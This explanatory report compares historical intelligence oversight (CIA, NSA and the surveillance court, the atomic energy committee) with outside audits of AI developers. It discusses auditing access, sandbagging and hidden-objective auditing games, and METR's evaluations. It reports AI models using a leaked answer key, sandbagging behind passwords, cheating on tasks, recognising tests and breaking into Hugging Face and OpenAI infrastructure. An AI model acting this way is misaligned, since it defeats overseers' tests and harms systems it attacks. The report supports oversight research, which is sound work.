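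The committee's staff read the documents at a site in Virginia, on computers that the CIA supplied. In 2010 CIA personnel removed several hundred documents that the agency had already provided. Staff later found drafts of an internal CIA review, which Feinstein said agreed with the committee on points that the agency's official response denied. The CIA suspected that the staff should never have had the drafts, and its employees searched the committee's part of the network. Feinstein accused the agency of the search on the Senate floor in March 2014. Brennan initially rejected the accusation, but he apologised after the CIA's inspector general found in July that five employees had improperly gained access. He appointed a board, which later recommended no punishment.

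The committee had a budget and a legal mandate, but its investigators depended for access to information on computers run by the CIA, the agency they were investigating. The CIA could search those computers and remove files from them.

President Obama had ended the programme in January 2009, before the inquiry started, but the study helped bring about a 2015 law in which Congress limited American interrogators to methods in the Army's manual. According to Document Afterlives, the full text of more than 6,700 pages remains classified, and the public has seen only the summary and findings.

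### The surveillance court and the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications for the American government. From May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court allowed it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which number called which, and when, but not what people said. The court met in secret and normally heard only the government's side. Its judges had more formal influence than any overseer in the earlier cases, because the programme could not continue unless they renewed it about every 90 days.

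The court's main condition was that NSA analysts could search the records only with a phone number they had specific grounds to link to a terrorist group. Each time the government asked for a renewal, it had to report how it was applying the rules.

In January 2009 the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court about a violation that had continued daily for more than two years. The NSA kept an "alert list" of phone numbers and compared it with the new records every day. The government had assured the court since August 2006 that the numbers on the list met the required standard. According to the court's *Order* (2009), only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list that January had approval, or about 11 percent.

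The explanation involved both confusion and a generous reading of the rules. Some NSA staff believed the condition applied only to records already stored in a particular archive. The court found this hard to believe, since the NSA itself decided when to move records into the archive. An NSA lawyer had drafted the first description of the list and asked colleagues to check its accuracy, but nobody corrected it. The NSA also said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. If that is right, an honest official could have sworn to a false description, and a judge might have missed the mistake even after questioning that official closely.

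Training did not solve the problem. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software so that they had to confirm each time that they wanted to enter the database. That winter, two analysts used another 280 unchecked numbers. The court concluded that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively".

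The US government (2009) had conceded that its descriptions were inaccurate but asked the court to leave the programme's authorisation unchanged. The court let collection continue. According to a government statement reposted by PogoWasRight, however, the court ordered the NSA to seek its approval before searching the records. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that the NSA reported further violations within two months.

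The government also misinformed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court about a different programme. In May 2011 it told the court that one method of collecting internet traffic picked up whole bundles of messages, including some with no connection to the target. The NSA had been doing this since before the court first approved the programme in 2008. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* that October described this in a footnote as the third substantial misrepresentation about a major programme in less than three years. The judge found part of the collection unlawful, and the NSA continued it under revised rules.

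Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out that the judge credited the government, fairly, with disclosing the error. The judges could halt a programme but had no inspectors or logs of their own, so they learned of a breach when the agency noticed it and chose to report it. The court acknowledged in its 2009 order that it had to rely heavily on the government to monitor itself. Of the three powers, the court had strong influence over decisions but almost no independent monitoring of compliance.

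Members of the congressional intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records but could not tell the public. At a Senate hearing on March 12, 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, and then said "not wittingly". Wyden had sent him the question the day before and knew that the answer was wrong. He asked Clapper's office afterwards to correct it, but the public answer stood until June, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about the programme. Clapper then called his reply "clearly erroneous" and said he had been thinking of a different programme.

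In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and allowed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to appoint outside lawyers to argue points the government might not raise. Senator Ron Wyden had sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee throughout. He followed the secrecy rules, so he had warned only in general terms that people would be shocked by how the government interpreted the law. Congress made the change only after Edward Snowden broke those rules by leaking classified documents in 2013.

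### A committee with information, staff and power

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the model for Mansfield's proposal. Congress created it in 1946 to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran nuclear research and made the country's nuclear bombs. The law required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so the committee did not have to know what to ask for. The committee could send bills directly to both chambers, and it authorised the Commission's spending. It had a large professional staff, and Snider notes that atomic energy was its senior members' main concern. The CIA opposed a similar committee for itself because a staff like that might investigate the agency instead of waiting for briefings.

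The committee's expertise could be very useful. In late 1960 some of its members and a scientist from a weapons laboratory visited American nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. In some places they found a single American guard standing between armed aircraft and their foreign crews. The committee urged the government to fit the weapons with electronic locks, and Kennedy ordered locks for weapons assigned to NATO in 1962. These legislators had seen the problem firsthand, understood it and had enough standing to influence the president.

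But the committee also wanted atomic energy to succeed. In 1956 two of its members sponsored a bill to make the government build more power reactors than the Eisenhower administration wanted. The next year two others sponsored the Price–Anderson Act, which limited what companies would have to pay after a nuclear accident. Several leading members came from states with large nuclear sites, including New Mexico and Washington. In 1974 Congress split up the Commission so that the same agency would no longer promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics increasingly saw the committee as the industry's champion, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

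An overseer may reach this state, called capture, without corruption. The committee's members believed in atomic power, and the law required the Commission to develop it. The people most willing to spend years learning about reactors also tended to like them. The committee had all three powers, so its failure came from how it chose to use them. An overseer that lacks these powers will fail when interests diverge, but having them does not make it want to use them on the public's behalf.

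### Whether Congress could have done better

In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), political scientist Amy Zegart blames Congress itself for much of the weakness of intelligence oversight. She argues that voters seldom reward the work. An intelligence programme brings fewer visible jobs to a district than a farm subsidy or an army base, few interest groups care about it, and members can't boast about secret successes. Expertise takes years to acquire, but for decades both chambers limited how long members could serve on the intelligence committees. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004. Much of the power over spending also stayed with the appropriations committees, so an agency could ignore the intelligence committees, which knew it best, and turn to the appropriators instead.

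Her explanation fits the early CIA well. By 1964 each subcommittee had four or five staff, twice as many as a decade before, to oversee an agency that operated around the world. The same chairmen also oversaw the far larger Defense Department. Snider quotes a former CIA lawyer who said that either job could take up all of a legislator's time. The intelligence committees solved part of that problem, but the 9/11 Commission still called their oversight "dysfunctional", according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function*.

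Defenders of Congress say that critics underestimate its contact with the CIA, whose director appeared before 16 different committees in 1958 alone. Most of those appearances, though, concerned world events, such as Soviet missiles and a coup in Iraq, rather than the agency's own conduct. A better argument is that Russell and Saltonstall agreed with what the CIA was doing. They thought the Soviet threat justified secrecy, and so did most of their colleagues and probably most voters. In this view, elected representatives chose to defer to the agency, as they were entitled to do. The Bay of Pigs gives this argument some support, because legislators heard the plan and let it go ahead. The argument is weaker for mail-opening and drug experiments, because the subcommittee leaders had never heard of these activities and so could not have consented to them.

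Defenders can also point to improvement. Congressional overseers had permanent staffs after 1976, and in 1989 Congress gave the CIA a statutory inspector general. The detention study would have been impossible in 1955, when the Senate subcommittee had nowhere to store documents. Because successful oversight of secret work often stays secret, failures probably dominate the public record. Even so, the later cases suggest that expertise and staff help only when the overseer can see records that the agency has not selected. McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms were of little use here either, because people whose phone records the NSA searched did not know they had anything to complain about.

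### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

AI developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, as the CIA did. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, and a stolen copy of the model could help them more. But overseers who accept this reasoning without limits end up like Saltonstall, taking on trust whatever is too sensitive to discuss. The cleared staff who read the CIA's files and the scientist whom Eisenhower sent to Omaha are better precedents, because they saw secret material without making it public.

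Overseers of AI developers also depend on the people they oversee for technical explanations, and the problem may be worse than it was with intelligence services. NSA engineers designed the agency's phone-records system, yet nobody understood all of it. AI developers train their models instead of writing each rule by hand, and can't fully explain how the models reach their answers. An overseer should therefore expect some false statements from people who believe them. Asking a company to certify that its description is accurate will catch some lies but few misunderstandings. To find misunderstandings, the overseer needs logs and tests of its own.

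Urgency also weakened civilian control, first when officers feared a surprise attack and later when the CIA feared another September 11. AI companies can similarly say that a rival or China will get ahead if they wait for an inspector. This may sometimes be true, but the evidence usually comes from the party that benefits from haste, so an overseer needs an independent way to judge how much harm a delay would do.

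A government controls its army through budgets and appointments. Unless the government is an important customer, it can't control an AI developer this way, because investors and customers fund the developer and its board chooses the chief executive. The developer's owners also have a financial reason to launch products early, which a general lacks, although military and intelligence agencies do compete for money and prestige.

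An army has a chain of command. When Kennedy disliked the nuclear plan, he could order officers to write another, and an officer who refused would have broken the law. No public official has that authority over an AI company's chief executive, which makes it harder to stop a company quickly. It also removes the danger of a superior ordering something improper and then helping to hide it, as Nixon did with an intelligence agency in Chile, unless the company works for a government.

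Intelligence agencies and AI companies differ most in their secrecy rules. An official who leaks classified information can go to prison, and that threat kept Wyden's colleagues and most NSA employees quiet. Companies rely mainly on trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements. These can still intimidate employees, particularly those who may lose shares or face a lawsuit, but a legislature can override them for safety information by passing an ordinary law. A company can also waive its own secrecy at any time. And because there are several frontier developers, whereas there was only one NSA, an overseer that examines more than one can notice when one company says a safeguard is impossible and another already uses it.

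## How much an auditor must see to find a fault

An AI auditor might see only a model's answers, or everything from its internal calculations to the minutes of the meeting that approved its release. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) started much of the current argument about how much access auditors need. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had mostly consisted of sending inputs and studying outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can do only this will miss serious faults.

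### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, an auditor can query a model and read its replies, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. It also allows the auditor to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code and the company's own test results.

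| Access | What the auditor can do | A fault the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Try many inputs and study the outputs | A backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that starts only after a secret phrase |
| Grey-box | Also see how close the model came to giving a different answer | A strange string of characters that defeats the safeguards, which is easier to find by tracing calculations back through the model |
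| White-box | Also inspect every internal calculation and retrain the model | A high safety score that the model earned because the test's answers were in its training data |
| Outside-the-box alone | Read how the company built and tested the model | A dangerous ability that nobody at the company has noticed |

A language model accepts so many inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose a model writes secure code unless the request mentions one particular firm. An auditor with black-box access would have to guess the firm's name, while one with the training data might come across it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

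An auditor who can fine-tune a model can find dangerous abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Researchers have undone almost all of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does the same learns what a thief could do with stolen weights.

In 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code alone, since a model's behaviour comes mainly from training, but that is a reason to examine the weights and training data, and inputs and outputs reveal little about either.

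Papers also define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts some of it as grey-box. Black-box access in the 2026 paper can include early checkpoints and a copy of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests, neither of which customers get. Readers of an audit therefore need to know specifically what the auditor could do.

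### Auditing games

Casper and colleagues showed that deeper access lets auditors use more techniques, but did not show how often those techniques find a fault that questioning the model would miss. Auditing games can measure this. One group prepares a model with a hidden fault and another group looks for it, so the first group can check whether the second found the fault.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the weights and training data found the objective, and a team that could only query the model did not. This supports the case for deeper access, but the comparison can't separate the value of the weights from that of the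 training data because the successful team had both. The game also included no innocent models made to look suspicious, so it did not test whether auditors would raise false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which researchers at AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI split into two teams. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do, for example by failing a test of hacking skill on purpose. One team prepared five models. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

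The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small programs trained to recognise a pattern in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The two that were sandbagging had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Probes detected one of them, but unusual behaviour in the other three models also triggered the probes.

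The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. However, training on a single correct answer to a test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the other models too, so it did not reliably show which ones were sandbagging. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to make that distinction. The study involved one team of auditors and models deliberately trained to fool them, so real faults may be easier to find, or harder if a model adapts to the auditor's methods.

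Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, provide the best evidence that deeper access does not always help. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to confess to it. The auditor, an AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses.

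With ordinary chat, the AI auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its investigations. Its best tool raised this to 58 percent without looking inside the model. With that tool, a second AI model wrote many different opening passages, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. White-box tools did less well, raising success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average on one of the easier groups of models. One tool meant to make models more honest reduced success to 22.3 percent across all the models. The auditor sometimes ignored useful evidence or could not tell it from noise. A human expert might have done better with the same tools, so the result reflects the auditor's skill as much as the value of access.

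Black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only a model's outputs, are least reliable for faults that the model does not put into words. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with a planted bias about race, gender or age. Some of these models used the bias in their written reasoning, while others reached the same biased answer without mentioning it. The more often a model mentioned the bias, the more often a black-box audit found it (correlation 0.79).

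### Trading access for data or computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much each additional piece of access helped an auditor, and whether more data or compute could make up for missing access. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's output. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor. Compute meant the size of the probe that did the auditing, which is a much narrower measure than the computing power a real auditor would need.

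The researchers trained probes with each combination of resources and tested them on new cases. They then drew curves through the combinations that produced equally good audits, like contour lines on a map. If a curve connects a combination of much access and little data to one of little access and much data, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other. If adding more of a resource never moves the auditor to a better curve, the extra amount is useless for that task.

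One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For example, a lending model that approves 70 percent of one group and 55 percent of another has a gap of 0.15. The researchers used artificial data to train 1,650 small classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into two categories.

Another task was to catch a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitute inputs that reversed the model's answer but kept its confidence about the same.

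In the last task, probes had to recognise lies by four large language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise answered correctly.

The table shows errors for the fairness task, where lower is better. For the other two tasks, it shows a detection score, the probability that a probe rates a random dishonest reply as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

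| Task | More data | More access | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detect a swapped response | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes |
| Detect a lie | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and by 0.06 with them | The first layer adds 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Adds at most 0.035 with the most data |

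Greater access to the model added little to the fairness audit, because the fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs and an auditor mostly needs enough of them. Greater access was essential for catching a cheating developer, since a probe that saw only the yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, however many queries it had. The hidden layer nearest the input helped detect cheating, probably because it retained details of the input that later layers had lost.

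In lie detection, more data could replace some of the missing access. A probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, close to the 0.92 of a probe given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. The trade-off between data and access differed between models. Reading only the replies gave a score of 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of Gemma would give an auditor of Mistral too little access. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could fully make up for missing hidden layers.

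These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lie. On Llama it fell to 0.49 when the model lied by choosing a different answer under pressure. More data often made the probes worse at recognising unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they had learned the peculiarities of the training examples. An auditor doesn't know in advance how a model might deceive, so the lower scores are closer to what they could expect.

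The experiments differ from a real audit in other ways. The small classifiers had five inputs each, and the researchers trained the probes on more than a thousand classifiers for which they already knew the right answer. An auditor usually has one enormous model and no such labelled examples. The simulated developer cheated in a single fixed way, whereas a real one could study the auditor's methods and adapt. The probes had no access to weights, training data, logs or staff, so the results can't show how much such access would help. They do show that an auditor should decide what fault it is looking for before it negotiates access.

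### Models that recognise a test

An auditor who sees only outputs also has to assume that the model behaves the same way outside the test. In March 2026, Anthropic described a case where Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model inferred from the style of the questions that they came from a test, identified the test, found the answer key and used it.

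Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, turn the problem into a simple subtraction:

ED = P(test) − P(use)

where P(test) is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions, P(use) is how often it occurs in ordinary use, and ED is the evaluation differential. In their example, a company promises that a model will scheme in no more than 10 percent of cases, and a test finds a rate of 5 percent. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25 percent, so the model passes the test and still breaks the promise.

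If an auditor reports only an average score, running more tests will not show whether a model behaves safely only when a prompt looks like a test. Suppose half of the prompts look like tests and half look like ordinary requests. A model that behaves safely on all the test-like prompts and none of the ordinary ones scores 50 percent, as does a model that behaves safely on half of each kind. To tell the two models apart, the auditor has to report results for each kind of prompt separately. The auditor can do this with black-box access if it can write prompts that the model does not recognise as tests.

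White-box access offers another way to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic used a tool for reading models' internal states and found signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of problems in a well-known coding test, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations with users who had agreed to share them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, warns that a model's silence about being tested is no evidence that it is unaware.

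An auditor may need to see a model's written reasoning as well as its answers to interpret a test result. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release or lead the company to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, so the answers alone gave no reason for caution. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test in 52 percent of those samples, compared with none in the comparison cases.

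Recognising a test does not always change how a model behaves. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, across 37 open models, the ability to detect a test was mostly only weakly related to a change in behaviour. But in a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, so recognising a test does affect how some models behave. A model that builds a working cyberattack in a test can clearly build one, so output-only tests remain useful for proving that a danger exists, but they are much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

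### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much a reader can rely on them. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure confidence in a finding, whether the finding is good or bad for the company. The levels differ mainly in how much dishonesty the auditor could detect.

| Level | What it requires | Deception it could detect | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
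|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions; some internal documents | No intentional concealment | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and interviews across the company | Selective reporting of good results, but not a sustained effort to hide something | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
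| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks; tamper-evident logs, inspection of chips, surprise visits and several independent teams | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company, including fairly small hidden training runs | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything it cannot test. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests to see whether they were done as described, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 adds records of how the company used its computing power, because training a secret model requires chips. A skilled deceiver could still tamper with the monitoring equipment, so AAL-4, which the paper compares to verifying an arms treaty, extends the checks to the hardware.

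Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The dates for those top levels are guesses that depend on large investments starting soon. Until AAL-3 audits become feasible, no AAL audit can rule out that a company is hiding something important.

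The levels apply to a whole company because an accurate test of one model can give a false impression of the company. For instance, a company might protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

Charnock and colleagues address the narrower task of testing one model for dangerous abilities. They define three access levels, each combining a degree of access to the model, information about it and time. At the lowest level, evaluators get black-box access, basic information and at least 20 business days, which is appropriate for most such tests under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The middle level adds fine-tuning and the probabilities the model assigns to words. The highest adds white-box access, full internal test reports and more time. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues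 thought companies could provide the middle level, but they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues also say that one kind of access does not appear to substitute for another, which seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues. For example, a backdoor can remain very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. Goyal and colleagues likewise found that no number of queries could replace internal access when a developer swapped responses. More data can help when outputs contain some trace of the fault, as in lie detection. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues accept that word probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because they let evaluators reach a reliable result from fewer samples.

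### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Developers have serious reasons to resist deep access. Training methods and weights are valuable, and Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Even limited access can leak information, because an evaluator can work out some of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

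The security risk extends beyond the company, because an auditor who tests its misuse filters will learn how to get past them. Training data and conversation logs may contain personal information that privacy law forbids the company to share. Export controls can limit which foreign nationals see certain technical material.

Other industries have found ways to share secrets with outsiders. Before a merger, each company may let a small "clean team" study confidential files in a closed-off "clean room", and keep the team out of decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. An AI developer could similarly have auditors work in a monitored room on its premises, using company laptops and accounts that expire. It could also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. These measures protect trade secrets well, because a competitor would gain little from one auditor's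 partial view.

Auditors often don't need a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, in which the auditor runs any analysis it wants on the model while the model stays on the developer's servers. This removes the easiest way to steal the model, though a determined auditor might still reconstruct parts of it from the results.

Secure computation could reduce how much a developer and its auditor have to trust each other. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs an agreed calculation without letting either party see the other's material. Anthropic and AISI have tried one for evaluations, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model or data, such as that it used a certain dataset, without revealing the model or data. Charnock and colleagues say such tools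 still need to become more efficient for very large calculations.

Most of these arrangements protect the developer better than the auditor. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that when an audit runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the tests. It could then train its next model to pass them. A secure room therefore needs to prevent the developer from watching the auditor's work as well as prevent the auditor from removing the developer's secrets.

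Privacy is harder to protect without weakening the audit. A developer could let auditors search a dataset under supervision, or have an AI system summarise records that are too sensitive to share. But a summary has the same problem that congressional overseers had with CIA briefings, because the company's system selects what to include. It would help if the auditor could choose a random sample of the original records and check the summary against them.

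These safeguards address most of the reasons for refusing access altogether, but not the reasons for limiting it to a few screened people. If a company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can when a client withholds records. Secrecy would then count against the company's safety claim, giving the company a reason to find a secure way to share the evidence.

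## What outside evaluators were allowed to examine before October 2026

Before October 2026, outside evaluators mostly depended on developers' consent, so each developer decided what evaluators could examine and how much they could publish. The nonprofit METR has described the terms of many of its exercises. Developers showed METR far more in 2026 than in 2023, but they usually kept some control over what it could tell the public.

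### Early tests of models

In early 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of, early access to several versions of GPT-4. The testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. Both improvements were relevant to the dangers the testers were looking for. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgment would require testers to fine-tune the model and test the final version.

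METR also tested Anthropic's Claude, and some people mistook the two exercises for audits. METR later corrected this, describing the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to inform a decision about release.

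Such sharing was rare for some time afterwards. METR's list of its model evaluations shows a gap of almost 17 months between the 2023 tests and an August 2024 report on GPT-4o. It includes two more reports from that autumn and six from partnerships with developers in 2025. Access became more frequent, but evaluators did not always get enough time. In April 2025 METR complained that it had been given little time to test OpenAI's o3. Rushed testers try fewer prompts and tools, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one the model lacks.

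Twelve of the fifteen evaluations on the list came from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, whose weights anyone could download. METR could test those without permission or a time limit, but published weights do not come with the developer's internal test results or incident records.

### Reviews of the companies' own risk reports

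Testing a finished model reveals little about how a company uses it or why the company believes it is safe. In October 2025 METR published its first review of a developer's written safety case. In the report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models could take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR followed up on particular arguments, Anthropic supplied more non-public evidence, some in writing and some in conversation.

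Because METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions, it could publish an outside opinion on redactions that readers could not check themselves. It found that the redactions were justified on balance by reasons Anthropic had stated publicly, and that they were accurately marked in the public text.

METR agreed that the risk was low, though it disagreed with part of the reasoning. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought Anthropic was vague about which tasks this covered and might be overconfident about its ability to catch a misbehaving model. This kind of review starts from the company's arguments, so it is better at finding weak arguments than facts the company left out. METR considered whether anything was missing and judged the evidence reasonably complete, but it could not search Anthropic's records itself.

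METR's *Featured Research* lists three further exercises with Anthropic in the spring of 2026. METR reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, tried to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and reviewed the part of a February risk report that dealt with models automating AI research. For the last of these, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its judgment changed during its dealings with the company. The update took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report, and METR promised another review if the actual changes materially affected its opinion.

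Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the next exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the four companies between February 16 and March 16. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It could also read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

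METR wrote a private report for each company before it wrote the public one. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. A company could therefore keep the details of an incident out of the public report but could not change METR's conclusion about it. Because a conclusion is harder to check without its evidence, METR stated that, except where the report noted it, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

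When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it use the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from the four-company exercise. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's text before publication. The two sides informally understood that these teams would look only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone.

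Even so, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also defended the arrangement, arguing that developers will share more technical detail if they can keep it from spreading. The informal understanding held in June, when METR's overall conclusion was fairly reassuring, but OpenAI would have a much stronger reason to break it if a finding threatened a launch.

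METR could not determine how capable the model was, even with more access to it. It tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that Sol could complete half the time. But Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and it relied partly on OpenAI's own results from other tests to judge the model's abilities. It added that testing before release can never show whether a model has merely learned to evade the company's monitoring, because finding out would require deep access to internal systems.

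### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The clearest test of access by consent came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law. On July 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, would assess the models' behavior and publish the terms of their engagement. OpenAI also had advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike check its understanding of the breach, but METR and Redwood were to publish their own findings.

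METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of an investigation at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI had originally planned only the first two-day visit. The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

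The investigators agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. OpenAI asked for the last question, which was sensible, although a positive answer would shift some of the blame from the models to the test. Everything else was out of scope, including the company's own conduct, how well its safeguards had worked, how far the intruders got and whether the planned repairs would be enough.

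Shortly before, METR had called for investigations of serious incidents that would trace a model's motives back to its training, according to The Decoder. But the agreed scope excluded training, whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, and whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited METR's investigation to a single week. METR's report gives the permitted period as June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the transcripts date from July 7 or later, so the newspaper's description is fair in practice. After July 13, the models went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told the newspaper that this later episode was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was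 fixing it. He has a point, since an investigation that covers nothing after July 13 can't show when, or whether, the company regained control.

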